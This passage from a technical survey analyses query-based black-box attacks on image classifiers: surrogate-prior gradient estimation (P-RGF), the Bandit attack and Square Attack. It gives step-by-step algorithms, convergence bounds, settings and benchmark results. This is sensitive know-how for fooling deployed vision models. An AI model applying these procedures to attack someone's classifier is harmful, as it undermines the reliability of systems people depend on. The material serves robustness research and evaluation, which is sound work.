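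| Surrogate | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 98.1%, 745 | 99.6%, 265 |
| Inception-v4 | 98.9%, 673 | 99.7%, 386 |
| Both, simple average of gradients | 98.2%, 592 | 99.8%, 282 |
| Both, projected | 99.1%, 348 | 99.6%, 151 |
| Both plus Inception-ResNet-v2, projected | 99.5%, 198 | 99.9%, 103 |

Each target was easier to attack with a surrogate from its own family. A simple average of the two gradients weights both surrogates equally, and on ResNet-50 it took slightly more queries than using ResNet-152 alone. In the projected version, the attacker makes the surrogates' gradients perpendicular to one another, measures the target's slope along each with one query, and weights them by those slopes. This gives the best direction available from any combination of the surrogates' gradients.

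Using three surrogates also cut the failure rate on Inception-v3 from plain RGF's 2.3% to 0.5%. The median run there took 50 queries, fewer than the 51 needed to test one batch of 50 random probes and the current image. At least half of the successful attacks therefore relied on surrogates alone, using queries only to check and weight them. The coarse grid hurt in this setting, raising the mean from 198 to 296 queries. Dong and colleagues explain that the grid makes random probes look worthwhile more often, so the attack uses 50 queries where a surrogate step would have been enough.

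### Convergence, and a prior that needs no surrogate

A bad surrogate could in principle make an attack slower than having none. Cheng, Wu and Zhu show how to rule this out. Their version of the estimator measures the slopes along v and along q random directions, all perpendicular to one another, and projects the gradient onto the space they span. Its expected squared cosine is

α² + (1 − α²)·q/(D − 1)

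This is at least q/D, the value for the equivalent estimator without a surrogate. A useless surrogate therefore adds one query per step but does no other harm.

They also connect the cosine to the length of the whole run. For a smooth convex function, if the expected squared cosine is at least a at every step, the expected gap to the minimum after T steps is at most

2L′R² / (a·(T + 1))

R bounds the distance to the minimum, and L′ depends on the curvature cap L and the step size. The number of steps needed is thus inversely proportional to a. A surrogate that kept a cosine of 0.05 on Inception-v3 would raise a from 0.00019 to 0.0027 and cut the steps in this bound by a factor of 14. In real attacks the surrogate's cosine falls over time and the functions aren't convex, so the bound is more useful for understanding the mechanism than for predicting the number of steps.

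Cheng, Wu and Zhu apply the same analysis to History-PRGF, which needs no surrogate because v is the previous step's estimate. The usefulness of the old estimate depends on the step size η, and the new prior keeps at least (1 − ηL)² of the previous squared cosine. At η = 1/L, the best step size for plain RGF, the guarantee is zero because the step may already have made all the progress possible in that direction. At half that step size, at least 25% of the squared cosine remains, and at a tenth, at least 81%.

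Short steps make less progress but give the next step a better prior, and the two effects roughly cancel. History-PRGF with any of a wide range of smaller step sizes provably matches, up to a constant factor, the convergence rate of RGF at its best step size. This is useful because an attacker doesn't know the smoothness constant L and would otherwise use queries to tune the step size η.

They tested this with targeted attacks on 500 MNIST handwritten digits, using 20 probes per step. Halving the step size from 0.2 to 0.1 raised plain RGF's median from 777 queries to 1,596. History-PRGF needed fewer queries at both step sizes, and its median rose only from 484 to 572. Halving the step again raised it to 704. The Bandit attack also carries its gradient estimate from one step to the next, but uses a different update rule.

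### What the query count leaves out

P-RGF assumes that the attacker has the weights of a model that performs much the same task as the target. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparative survey of query-only attacks, lists this among the method's assumptions. Plain RGF, the Bandit attack and Square Attack need no such model. In the ImageNet tests, the surrogate sorted images into the same set of classes as the targets, which is about the best match an attacker could hope for. The query count includes the probes used to estimate α, but not the work of training or obtaining the surrogate and computing its gradients.

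It is therefore unfair to rank P-RGF against the other three on raw query counts, because much of its lead over plain RGF comes from the surrogate, which the other attacks could not use. This objection is weaker when the target labels everyday photographs, since anyone can download a similar classifier, but much stronger when the target's classes or training data are private.

A fairer comparison is with a rival method that uses the same surrogate. Ma, Cheng and colleagues (2020) made this comparison in *Switching Transferable Gradient Directions for Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, with an attack called SWITCH. At each step, SWITCH moves the image along the surrogate's gradient and queries the result. If the loss worsens, it tries the opposite direction and keeps the better of the two. Each step takes one or two queries and uses no random probes.

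On a DenseNet-121 trained on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, under the l2 norm, the results were:

| Attack | Success | Mean queries over successes |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate's gradient, never reversed | 25.6% | 399 |
| SWITCH | 98.6% | 174 |
| P-RGF | 99.5% | 1,218 |
| Plain RGF | 99.4% | 1,485 |

Checking the direction with a single query was evidently far more useful than P-RGF's analysis suggests. P-RGF also measures the slope along v, but when that slope is small it sends 50 more random probes, whereas SWITCH accepts whatever small gain v or its opposite offers and goes to the next step. P-RGF did succeed on slightly more images.

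Attacks that use a surrogate can also do worse than attacks that don't. On the same classifier under the l-infinity norm, Square Attack succeeded on every image with a mean of 160 queries, while P-RGF succeeded on 94.5% with a censored mean of 1,384. In targeted l2 attacks on three TinyImageNet classifiers, P-RGF's success rate was 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points below plain RGF's, and its censored mean query count was slightly higher on all three. Surrogates are less useful when the attack aims for a particular wrong label. Ma and colleagues measured the cosines for eight surrogates against one CIFAR-10 classifier, and every one was lower in targeted attacks than in untargeted ones.

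The average cosine predicts the query count imperfectly. In the untargeted CIFAR-10 test, SWITCH averaged 48 queries with a surrogate whose cosine was 0.184 and 116 with one whose cosine was 0.221. *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack Transferability* (2020) also reports that success without queries depends heavily on the pair of surrogate and target models. Its method feeds the direction from a stronger surrogate-based attack into P-RGF during the last five iterations.

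Later methods try to improve the prior. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) describes two, LeBA and the Simulator attack, that keep updating the surrogate from the target's outputs, which could counter the fading seen in P-RGF. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) describes others that learn in advance what successful perturbations look like. One, CGAttack, learns a distribution of perturbations from surrogates, then keeps part of it fixed and adjusts the rest using queries to the target. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) extends the projection method to label-only access, again with several surrogates, and derives the expected cosine for that setting.

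## The Bandit attack: carrying a gradient estimate from step to step

RGF discards its gradient estimate after each step and starts the next one from scratch, although the image has barely changed. The Bandit attack keeps the estimate and uses each new pair of queries to correct it. Ilyas and colleagues designed it to exploit the fact that the gradient changes slowly during an attack and tends to be similar at neighbouring pixels.

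The Bandit attack takes its name from bandit optimisation, the study of repeated decisions with limited feedback. The standard example is a gambler at a row of slot machines, or one-armed bandits, who sees only the payout of the machine just played. In each round, the player chooses an action and learns only the loss from that action. The losses can change from one round to the next. The player therefore keeps a record of what has worked, updates it after each round and uses it to choose the next action. The player's total loss is usually compared with that of the best single action, picked in hindsight.

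In the attack, the action is a guess g at the direction of the gradient, and the loss of that guess is

ℓ(g) = −∇L(x)ᵀg / ‖g‖

Here L is the classifier's loss, which this attack tries to raise, so ℓ is lowest when g points the same way as the gradient. The attacker can't compute ℓ without the weights, but can measure it by moving the image slightly along g. The running record is a vector v, which Ilyas and colleagues call the latent vector, and the guess in each round is v itself. Comparing the guesses with the best fixed guess in hindsight suits this problem only if one fixed direction would do well for the whole run. Ilyas and colleagues prove no bound on the number of queries the attack needs, so the evidence for it is experimental.

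### One round

Under the l2 norm, a round goes as follows.

1. Draw a random direction u with a length of about one.
2. Query the image at two nearby points, x + σ(v + δu) and x + σ(v − δu).
3. Compute Δ = [L(first point) − L(second point)] / (σδ) · u.
4. Replace v with v + κΔ.
5. Move the image a distance η in the direction of v, and project it back into the allowed region if necessary.

The number δ sets how far the two guesses depart from v, σ sets how far each probe moves the image, and κ sets how strongly one measurement changes the record. (The published pseudocode subtracts the two losses in the opposite order. With the plus sign in step 4, that would turn v away from the gradient.)

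In an example image with two colour values, the true gradient is (3, 1) and v is currently (1, 1), so the cosine between them is 0.894. With u = (0.6, −0.8), σ = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, the first probe raises the loss by 0.041 and the second by 0.039. Their difference divided by σδ is 2, so Δ = 2u = (1.2, −1.6). With κ = 0.1, v becomes (1.12, 0.84), and its cosine with the gradient rises to 0.949.

In the first version of their paper, Ilyas and colleagues report that alternating one correction of v with one image step worked best. The attacker could instead refine v over many rounds before moving the image.

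Both probes contain the same σv, so v largely cancels out of their difference, which is about 2σδ times the slope along u. This makes v close to a running sum of NES estimates, each made from a single direction. History-PRGF, the version of RGF that reuses its last estimate, spends a query at every step to measure the slope along the old direction. Cheng and colleagues calculate that its total query count is roughly proportional to (q + 1)/q, where q is the number of new directions per step, so with one new direction the extra query doubles the total. The Bandit attack avoids this extra query but never directly checks that v still points uphill.

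The definition of ℓ requires dividing the guess by its length, a step the pseudocode omits. This division changes the updates slightly by shrinking the corrections as v grows longer, so a well-established v turns more slowly.

Under the l-infinity norm, the image step uses only the sign of each entry of v, and the update keeps every entry between −1 and 1. For each entry, the attacker sets p = (v + 1)/2 and computes

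new p = p·e^(κΔ) / [p·e^(κΔ) + (1 − p)·e^(−κΔ)]

new v = 2·(new p) − 1

One can read p as the attacker's current probability that the slope is positive. Starting from v = 0, three corrections with κΔ = 0.5 take the entry v to 0.46, 0.76 and 0.91. Further corrections in the same direction would bring v closer to 1 without reaching it, while three equal corrections in the opposite direction would return it from 0.91 to 0.

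### What the old estimate is worth

Ilyas and colleagues checked that old estimates stay useful by following NES attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images and comparing the true gradients at successive steps. The cosine similarity between them was typically about 0.9. The gradients stayed correlated even with steps of length 4, which is close to the whole perturbation radius in many l2 attacks.

If the gradient didn't change, the running sum v after t rounds would have a cosine of about √(t/(d + t)) with the gradient, where d is the number of unknowns. For Inception-v3 without tiling, that gives 0.0137 after 50 rounds, or 100 queries. RGF reaches the same cosine with 51 queries, so the Bandit attack is slower at first. But RGF then starts a new estimate, while the cosine for v would keep rising, to 0.135 by the end of a 10,000-query budget.

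A turning gradient puts a ceiling on this improvement. Meier, Mujika and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Gradient Estimation in Evolutionary Strategies With Past Descent Directions*, analyse a method that combines the previous estimate with P new random directions in the best possible way. Let c be the cosine between the old estimate and the old gradient, and α the cosine between the old gradient and the new one. If the gradient turns in a random direction, the new estimate has an expected squared cosine of

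[α²c² + (1 − α²)(1 − c²)/(d − 1)]·(1 − P/(d − 1)) + P/(d − 1)

The term α²c² is the old alignment that remains after the turn, and the last term is what the new directions add. Alignment stops growing when the new directions add only as much as the turn removes. The table gives that level for Inception-v3 with one new direction per round, along with the sum of squared cosines used earlier to measure guaranteed progress.

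| Method | Cosine between successive gradients | Highest sustained cosine of the estimate | Squared cosines, summed over 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carried estimate, two queries per round | 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.12 |
| Carried estimate, two queries per round | 0.99 | 0.014 | 0.96 |
| Carried estimate, two queries per round | 0.999 | 0.043 | 9.3 |
| RGF, 50 new probes per step | any | 0.014 | 0.037 |

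Even when the cosine between successive gradients is 0.9, the carried estimate guarantees about three times as much progress per query as RGF. Its steps are less accurate, but it takes 5,000 of them while RGF takes 196. These figures somewhat overstate the Bandit attack's progress, because it combines v and u less efficiently than Meier and colleagues' method. However, the assumption that the gradient turns randomly at each step is probably too pessimistic. It implies that a cosine of 0.9 per step would fall to 0.35 after ten steps, and the correlation that Ilyas and colleagues found across much longer steps suggests that real gradients keep more of their direction.

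The estimate v can also become outdated, because the additive update keeps every past correction at its original weight. Suppose the gradient holds steady for 1,000 rounds and then turns by a right angle. The attack needs about another 1,000 rounds, or 2,000 queries, before the new corrections in v add up to as much as the old ones. Until then, v points more along the old direction, which no longer raises the loss, than along the new one. RGF would have a new estimate after 51 queries. The lag is worst late in a long run, when v contains the most history, and it is the hard images that require long runs.

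Noisy measurements do less damage to a running sum than to some other forms of memory. Meier and colleagues used random probes to train a network that recognises handwritten digits, and carrying over the last direction cut the steps needed to reach a given loss from 727 to 295. When they randomly shuffled the measured values in a fifth of the updates, this advantage largely disappeared, because their method discarded the old direction after one bad reading along it. Carrying over the last four directions fixed this. In the Bandit attack, a bad reading adds one wrong correction to the running sum v but doesn't erase the earlier ones.

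### What tiling is worth

The second regularity is that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients. Ilyas and colleagues divided the gradients of 5,000 ImageNet images into square tiles and replaced the values in each tile with their average. The averaged gradients had a fairly high cosine similarity with the originals, even for large tiles.

The attack therefore stores one entry of v per tile and colour, and enlarges v to the size of the image before each probe and each image step. With tiles of 6 by 6 pixels, v has about 7,500 entries on Inception-v3, as with the coarse grid for RGF. If the tiles captured the whole gradient and the gradient stayed fixed, the cosine similarity between v and the gradient would reach 0.25 after 1,000 queries, compared with 0.043 without tiling.

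Averaging fails where slopes within a tile differ sharply. If half the pixels have a slope of +3 and the other half −3, the average is zero and the probes detect no slope. Moving the two halves in opposite directions would raise the loss quickly, but the attack can only move all the pixels in a tile together. More queries cannot fix a tile that is too coarse, though they eventually correct a v that lags behind the gradient.

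### The test against NES

Ilyas and colleagues compared the Bandit attack with NES on 10,000 ImageNet images, using Inception-v3, untargeted attacks and a limit of 10,000 queries. The radius was 0.05 under l-infinity and 5 under l2. They ran the Bandit attack with v at full resolution, which tests the carried estimate alone, and also with tiling added.

| Norm | Attack | Failure rate | Mean queries over successes | Mean queries on images NES solved |
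|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | NES | 22.2% | 1,735 | 1,735 |
| l-infinity | Bandit, carried estimate only | 11.6% | 1,781 | 1,214 |
| l-infinity | Bandit, carried estimate and tiling | 4.6% | 1,117 | 703 |
| l2 | NES | 34.4% | 2,938 | 2,938 |
| l2 | Bandit, carried estimate only | 30.4% | 2,690 | 2,421 |
| l2 | Bandit, carried estimate and tiling | 15.5% | 1,858 | 999 |

In the l-infinity attacks, carrying the gradient estimate from step to step halved the failure rate and used 30% fewer queries than NES on the images that NES solved. Its plain average was still 46 queries higher than that of NES, because the extra images it solved were hard ones. With tiling added, the reduction on the images NES solved was 59%, compared with 36% in the plain averages. The three attacks rank in the same order by censored mean: 3,570 queries for NES, 2,734 with the carried estimate and 1,526 with both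 the carried estimate and tiling.

Under l-infinity, the carried estimate and the tiling contributed about equally. On the images NES solved, the first saved 521 queries and the second another 511. Under l2, tiling contributed more. The carried estimate saved 517 queries and cut the failure rate by 4 percentage points, while tiling saved another 1,422 queries and cut the failure rate by another 15 points. This split depends on the order in which the two were added, because Ilyas and colleagues did not test tiling on its own. The coarse-grid version of RGF comes closest to such a test. It carries nothing from step to step, and it cut queries on Inception-v3 by 30%.

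The Bandit attack's advantage over NES was less reliable on other classifiers. Under l-infinity, the failure rate fell from 10.4% with NES to 3.4% with the full Bandit attack on ResNet-50, and from 10.5% to 8.4% on VGG-16. Under l2, it barely changed on ResNet-50 (10.1% to 9.7%) and rose on VGG-16, from 11.6% to 17.2%. The rise on VGG-16 is easy to miss because the Bandit attack's successes took a mean of 594 queries, less than half the 1,244 for NES. Ilyas and colleagues reused their Inception-v3 settings, which may explain the failures.

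The same VGG-16 test shows that the column for images NES solved includes failed Bandit runs. The Bandit attack's average there is 1,219 queries, twice its mean over successes, and dropping the images NES failed on could have raised the mean over successes to 691 at most. If failed runs are counted as the full 10,000 queries, then on Inception-v3 under l-infinity the Bandit attack averaged about 8,100 queries on the images NES failed on with the carried estimate alone, and 4,400 when tiling was added. With the carried estimate alone, most of these images therefore took close to 10,000 queries or were not solved within that limit.

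At least some attacks that fail within a fixed budget would succeed with more queries. In a separate l2 test on Inception-v3, Ilyas and colleagues removed the query limit and ran the attack until it succeeded on every image. It took 4,455 queries on average with the carried estimate alone and 2,297 when tiling was added.

On CIFAR-10 photographs, the full attack cut the failure rate against Inception-v3 from 22% to 0.6%. Tiling suited this test unusually well because Ilyas and colleagues had enlarged the photographs from 32 to 299 pixels a side, so each 10-pixel-wide tile covered about one original pixel.

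### How much depends on the settings

The size of the Bandit attack's lead depends partly on how well the experimenter tunes NES. In the first version of the paper, Ilyas and colleagues tested 1,000 images under l-infinity and reported a mean of 3,549 queries for NES, with a failure rate of 22.4%. Carrying the gradient estimate from step to step seemed to cut that mean by 58%, to 1,481. They then raised the number of NES samples per step from 50 to 100 and the step size from 0.001 to 0.01. In the later test, NES averaged 1,735 queries with almost the same failure rate, and the plain averages no longer showed that saving.

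*Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (Wang, 2022) repeated the l-infinity comparison on 1,000 images with the same radius, budget and type of classifier. NES failed on 13.2% of the images with a mean of 1,763 queries, and the Bandit attack failed on 8.4% with a mean of 1,339. NES failed 1.6 times as often as the Bandit attack, compared with 4.8 times in the original test. The Bandit attack also failed less often than NES on ResNet-50 (3.4% against 8.7%) and VGG-16 (4.6% against 6.5%).

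The full Bandit attack has five settings to choose. Ilyas and colleagues set them by grid search, which means trying combinations of values and keeping the best. The three versions of their paper list these values for l-infinity attacks on ImageNet:

| Setting | First version | Conference version | Revised preprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate for v (κ) | 0.000001 | 100 | 100 |
| Image step (η) | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
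| Exploration (δ) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.0 |
| Probe length (σ) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Tile side, in pixels | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The learning rate rose by a factor of 100 million after the first version, partly because the update rule also changed. The two later versions report identical results from different settings, so at least one list of settings cannot be the one that produced those results. For anyone repeating the test, the configuration files in the code that Ilyas, Engstrom and Madry released are a better source.

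The discrepancy matters because the attacker has to detect the difference in loss between the two probes, which is 2σδ times the slope along u. For a gradient of length one and no tiling, that is about 0.0004 with the revised preprint's values and 0.0000004 with the conference version's. Networks usually compute in 32-bit arithmetic, which resolves differences of about 0.0000001 between numbers close to one, so rounding errors could hide the smaller signal. Rounding to 8-bit files is also a problem, as it is for RGF. The l2 attack's probes are even shorter than RGF's, so both would round back to the original image, and v would stay at its starting value of zero.

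The 10,000-query limit also excludes the queries used in the grid search. At the censored mean of 1,526 queries per image, testing one combination of settings on 100 images takes about 150,000 queries. Trying three values for each of the five settings makes 243 combinations and takes 37 million queries, which would cost about $89,000 at the Clarifai price. It would be more sensible for an attacker to tune the settings on their own classifier, but those settings could then work poorly on the target, as may have happened with VGG-16.

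## Square Attack: random search without a gradient

Square Attack is a form of random search, a method dating from 1963. Andriushchenko and colleagues adapted it to image classifiers mainly by choosing which random changes to propose. Square Attack has one main setting to tune, compared with the Bandit attack's five. Each query tests a change about as large as the radius allows, while the Bandit attack's probes change the image so little that rounding can erase them.

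### The l-infinity version

An attack on a colour image goes as follows.

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. Each stripe shifts each of its three colour channels by ε or −ε, at random. Query the result.
2. Look up the side length h for the current query in a fixed schedule.
3. Pick a random position for a square of h by h pixels.
4. For each colour channel, pick a sign at random, and set every pixel in the square to its original value plus or minus ε.
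5. Query the result. Keep the change if the margin has fallen, and otherwise undo it.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the margin is negative or the budget runs out.

With ε = 0.05, a value that starts at 0.50 is always at 0.45 or 0.55 during the run. Values close to 0 or 1 may move less, because the attack clips them to the valid range. Andriushchenko and colleagues observed that successful l-infinity perturbations usually have nearly all their values at −ε or +ε, so the restriction barely limits the attack.

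The margin never rises during a run, because the attack undoes every change that fails to lower it. RGF takes each step without first testing whether it lowers the margin. Square Attack's changes are also too large for rounding to erase, since flipping a value from −ε to +ε moves it by about 25 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. However, a rejected square does almost nothing to guide later proposals, because the attack keeps no record of it and may propose the same square again.

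### How the squares shrink

The setting p is the share of the image that the first square covers. For an image w pixels wide, the square's side is √(p·w²), rounded to the nearest whole number. With a budget of 10,000 queries, the attack halves p after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 queries. The table shows the results for a 224-pixel image and a starting p of 0.05, the value that Andriushchenko and colleagues use for l-infinity attacks on ImageNet.

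| Queries | Side in pixels | Share of the image per square | Average number of times the squares cover each pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 50 | 5.0% | 0.5 |
| 11–50 | 35 | 2.4% | 1.0 |
| 51–200 | 25 | 1.2% | 1.9 |
| 201–1,000 | 18 | 0.65% | 5.2 |
| 1,001–2,000 | 13 | 0.34% | 3.4 |
| 2,001–4,000 | 9 | 0.16% | 3.2 |
| 4,001–6,000 | 6 | 0.07% | 1.4 |
| 6,001–8,000 | 4 | 0.03% | 0.6 |
| 8,001–10,000 | 3 | 0.02% | 0.4 |

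Large squares find the coarse structure of the perturbation and small ones refine it, much as gradient methods take shorter steps towards the end. But late queries achieve little. A square 3 pixels wide changes 27 colour values, compared with 7,500 for the first squares. It has 394,272 possible combinations of position and colour, and the last 2,000 queries test about 0.5% of them. If the margin is still well above zero after 8,000 queries, the run will probably fail, even if some untested squares would have helped.

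Implementations differ slightly from the published schedule. Torchattacks, a library of attack code, halves p an extra time, after 500 queries, and the list that Wang presents as the original includes the same step. After that, the squares are one stage smaller than in the table, and the last ones are 2 pixels wide instead of 3.

### The l2 version

An l2 bound limits the total size of the perturbation, so a larger change in one part of the image leaves less for the rest. The l2 version of the attack therefore moves perturbation around the image. It starts by filling a 5 × 5 grid of tiles with a fixed pattern and scaling the whole perturbation to an l2 norm of ε. For each query, it then picks two random windows of equal size, erases the perturbation in one, and uses the freed norm to strengthen the perturbation in the other.

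The pattern has a positive half and a negative half, placed side by side or one above the other. Each half peaks at its centre, where its magnitude is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on. Each ring of pixels further out drops the largest remaining term, first the 1 and then the 1/4, so the magnitude falls towards the edge. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose this shape because successful l2 perturbations tend to change a few pixels a lot and the rest only slightly.

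The attack adds the pattern to what the strengthened window already contains, after scaling both to length one and giving the pattern a random sign in each colour channel. It then rescales the sum, channel by channel, to a length of

√(squared length in the two windows + one third of the unused squared length)

Clipping values to the valid range can leave some of the allowed perturbation length unused. Suppose that in one channel of a three-channel image the two windows have squared lengths of 0.3 and 0.5, and that the unused squared length across the whole image is 0.3. Each channel gets a third of the unused amount, so the strengthened window has a length of √(0.3 + 0.5 + 0.1), or about 0.95. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that the whole perturbation again has length exactly ε before clipping.

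The shrinking schedule is the same, but with p = 0.1 and a minimum side of 3 pixels, so the first windows are 71 pixels wide on a 224-pixel image. Unlike under l-infinity, a proposal can fail even if the new pattern helps, because the perturbation it replaces may have been helping more.

### Why squares, and why one sign per channel

Andriushchenko and colleagues give two arguments for the shape and colouring of the squares. The first concerns convolutional networks, such as Inception-v3, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, whose first layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. Each output is a weighted sum of the s × s pixels under the filter. An attacker who does not know the weights and can change only k pixels can potentially influence an output most by changing every pixel that feeds into it.

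The Square Attack paper proves that, for a given number of pixels, a square or the nearest shape to one contains the largest number of complete s × s windows. A rectangle of a by b pixels contains (a − s + 1)(b − s + 1) such windows. With 36 pixels and a 3 × 3 filter, a 6 × 6 square contains 16 windows, a 4 × 9 rectangle has 14, a 3 × 12 rectangle has 10, and a 2 × 18 strip has none.

This argument gives only an upper bound on the effect. To reach it, the change at each pixel must have the same sign as the filter's weight there, which is impossible when the square has one sign throughout and the filter has mixed signs. Edge-detecting filters typically have weights that sum to zero, so they would respond to such a square only along its border. ResNet-50's first-layer filters are also 7 pixels wide, so after query 4,000 the squares are too small to contain a complete filter window.

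The second argument is that the gradient tends to be similar at neighbouring pixels, which the Bandit attack exploits with its tiles. If the gradient is the same at every pixel in an h by h block, changing all the pixels in the same direction has h² times the effect of changing one. With an independent random sign for each pixel, most of the effects cancel and the total is typically about h times that of one pixel. For a square 50 pixels wide, the multiples are 2,500 and about 50.

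The cosine similarity with the gradient allows a comparison with RGF. Ignoring clipping and the image's edges, the squared cosine of a square with independent signs averages 1/d, where d is the number of colour values. This is no better than a single random direction. If the gradient is uniform within the square in each channel, one sign per channel raises the average to h²/d. A 224-pixel image has 150,528 colour values, which gives these typical cosines:

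| Proposal or estimate | Queries | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Square of any size, independent signs | 1 | 0.003 |
| 3-pixel square, one sign per channel | 1 | 0.008 |
| 50-pixel square, one sign per channel | 1 | 0.129 |
| RGF estimate from 50 probes | 51 | 0.018 |

Real gradients are not uniform across 50 pixels, so the third figure is too optimistic. About half of all proposals also point the wrong way, and the attack must use a query to detect each one. Still, a large uniform square needs only a small part of this advantage to beat 50 blind probes. Unlike the Bandit attack's tiles, the squares can lie anywhere and get smaller, so the attack can later correct a region where a large square was too coarse.

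### The convergence result and its limit

Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that a version of random search converges for a smooth function g. Each random change δ must be zero on average and meet two conditions: its expected squared length is at most γₜ²C, and for every direction v, the expected size of its inner product with v is at least C̃γₜ‖v‖. The second condition means that no direction is invisible to the proposals. If the step size γₜ is γ/√T for a run of T proposals, then

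smallest expected gradient length ≤ 2/(γ·C̃·√T) · [g(start) − expected g(end) + γ²CL/2]

where L caps how quickly the gradient changes. The proof uses the fact that random search keeps only changes that help. Proposals point uphill and downhill equally on average, so the expected drop at each step is at least half the expected size of the inner product with the gradient, minus a penalty for curvature. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√T.

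A small gradient does not mean the label has changed, since the search may have converged to a point where the margin is still positive. The theorem also does not account for the limit on the radius, and it assumes that steps become shorter as the budget grows, whereas Square Attack flips values by the full 2ε throughout.

More importantly, the second condition fails for the squares that the attack uses. The counterexample is a gradient that alternates between +1 and −1 like a chessboard. A 2 × 2 square with one sign per channel covers two of each, so its inner product with the gradient is zero wherever it is placed. In a 3 × 3 square, eight of the nine gradient entries cancel. (The published formula for this pattern, (−1)^(kl) at row k and column l, does not cancel over a 2 × 2 square, but (−1)^(k+l) does.)

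The condition does hold if every pixel in the square gets its own random sign, so the theorem covers that variant. The counterexample rules out this proof for the actual attack but does not show that the attack fails in practice. It does show that squares with one sign per channel barely detect a gradient that alternates from pixel to pixel.

### What each design choice contributes

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the design choices separately on 1,000 ImageNet images, with ResNet-50 as the target, an l-infinity radius of 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries. Every variant had a failure rate of 0.0%, so the average query counts are not distorted by leaving out hard images.

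| Shape of the change | Signs | Start | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | independent | vertical stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered pixels | independent | random | 393 | 132 |
| Scattered pixels | one per channel | vertical stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | independent | vertical stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Square | one for all channels | vertical stripes | 129 | 18 |
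| Rectangle | one per channel | vertical stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | one per channel | random | 91 | 26 |
| Square | one per channel | random squares | 90 | 20 |
| Square | one per channel | horizontal stripes | 83 | 18 |
| Square | one per channel | vertical stripes | 73 | 11 |

Grouping the pixels into a square cut the mean number of queries from 401 to 153, even with independent signs. The filter argument can explain this drop, because scattered pixels rarely fill a filter's window. With independent signs, the average squared cosine is 1/d whether the pixels are scattered or adjacent, so the gradient argument cannot account for the difference.

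Using one sign per channel then cut the mean from 153 to 73. For scattered pixels, the same change cut it only from 401 to 339, which fits the gradient argument because distant pixels are less likely to have similar slopes. Using the same sign for all three channels, which allows only lighter and darker squares, raised the mean for squares from 73 to 129.

The test of squares against rectangles is harder to interpret. Andriushchenko and colleagues multiplied the two sides by separate random factors, so the rectangles varied in area as well as shape. Some of the gap between 93 and 73 may come from badly sized rectangles.

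The striped start mostly helps on easy images. Compared with a random start, it cut the median number of queries from 26 to 11 but the mean only from 91 to 73. When the attack changed scattered pixels instead of squares, the striped start cut the median from 132 to 48 but left the mean slightly higher. On VGG-16 the attack's median was one query, so the stripes alone changed the label on at least half the images. The larger gaps are unlikely to be due to chance, since ten runs of the full attack with different random seeds gave a mean of 72 queries with a standard deviation of 2.

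The l2 version, tested on the same classifier with a radius of 5, depends far less on its starting pattern.

| Pattern | Start | Failure rate | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent signs | grid of the pattern | 3.3% | 1,050 | 324 |
| One peak instead of two | grid of the pattern | 0.7% | 650 | 171 |
| Full pattern | Gaussian noise | 0.4% | 696 | 189 |
| Full pattern | vertical stripes | 0.8% | 655 | 186 |
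| Full pattern | grid of the pattern | 0.7% | 616 | 170 |

Only independent signs did serious damage, raising the failure rate almost fivefold. The second peak made little difference.

The choice of random changes also matters in other search methods. Roith, Bungert and Wacker (2025), in *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies*, study a method that moves a group of trial images towards a weighted average of the best ones while adding random noise. In one test, they built perturbations from the wave patterns of the discrete cosine transform. Switching to noise based on the same transform raised the method's success rate on Inception-v3 from 19.6% to 59.1%.

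### How much the schedule matters

On ResNet-50, the l-infinity attack works well with a wide range of starting sizes. Andriushchenko and colleagues tried ten values of p from 0.0125 to 0.4, which correspond to first squares between 25 and 142 pixels wide. The failure rate stayed at 0.0%, with a mean below 140 queries and a median below 20. However, ResNet-50 is easy to attack at the radius of 0.05 used in these tests. With p at its usual value, cutting the radius to 4/255, or about 0.016, raised the mean from 73 to 652 queries.

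Wang tested the timing of the halvings on three classifiers. One alternative list made seven of its nine halvings within the first 1,000 queries, compared with five in the standard code. This raised the mean number of queries from 218 to 272 on Inception-v3 and from 78 to 92 on ResNet-50. A milder rearrangement changed the means to 236 and 74. Failure rates were almost identical, and Wang concluded that the original list is not optimal but moving the halvings gains little.

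Wang also tried changing several squares per query. With 16 squares, the mean number of queries on Inception-v3 roughly doubled, to 431, and the failure rate rose from 0.4% to 0.9%. The attack can only accept or reject the whole group after each query, so one harmful square can cancel the benefit of several good ones.

Adapting the size during the run helps more. *Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks* (Yatsura, Metzen and Hein, 2021) describes two small neural networks trained to choose the size and colour of each square. The networks' inputs are the share of the budget already used and how often recent proposals succeeded. The size network shrinks the squares more slowly when many proposals are succeeding, which makes sense because large squares are still working.

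The networks were trained on a CIFAR-10 classifier and then used to attack ordinary ImageNet classifiers with a radius of 0.05. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 images that each classifier still labelled correctly. Each classifier labelled about 77% correctly before the attack.

| Classifier | Schedule | 500 queries | 1,000 queries | 2,500 queries | 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
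| ResNet-50 | fixed | 8.8% | 5.1% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50 | learned | 2.9% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Inception-v3 | fixed | 16.6% | 6.1% | 2.3% | 1.0% |
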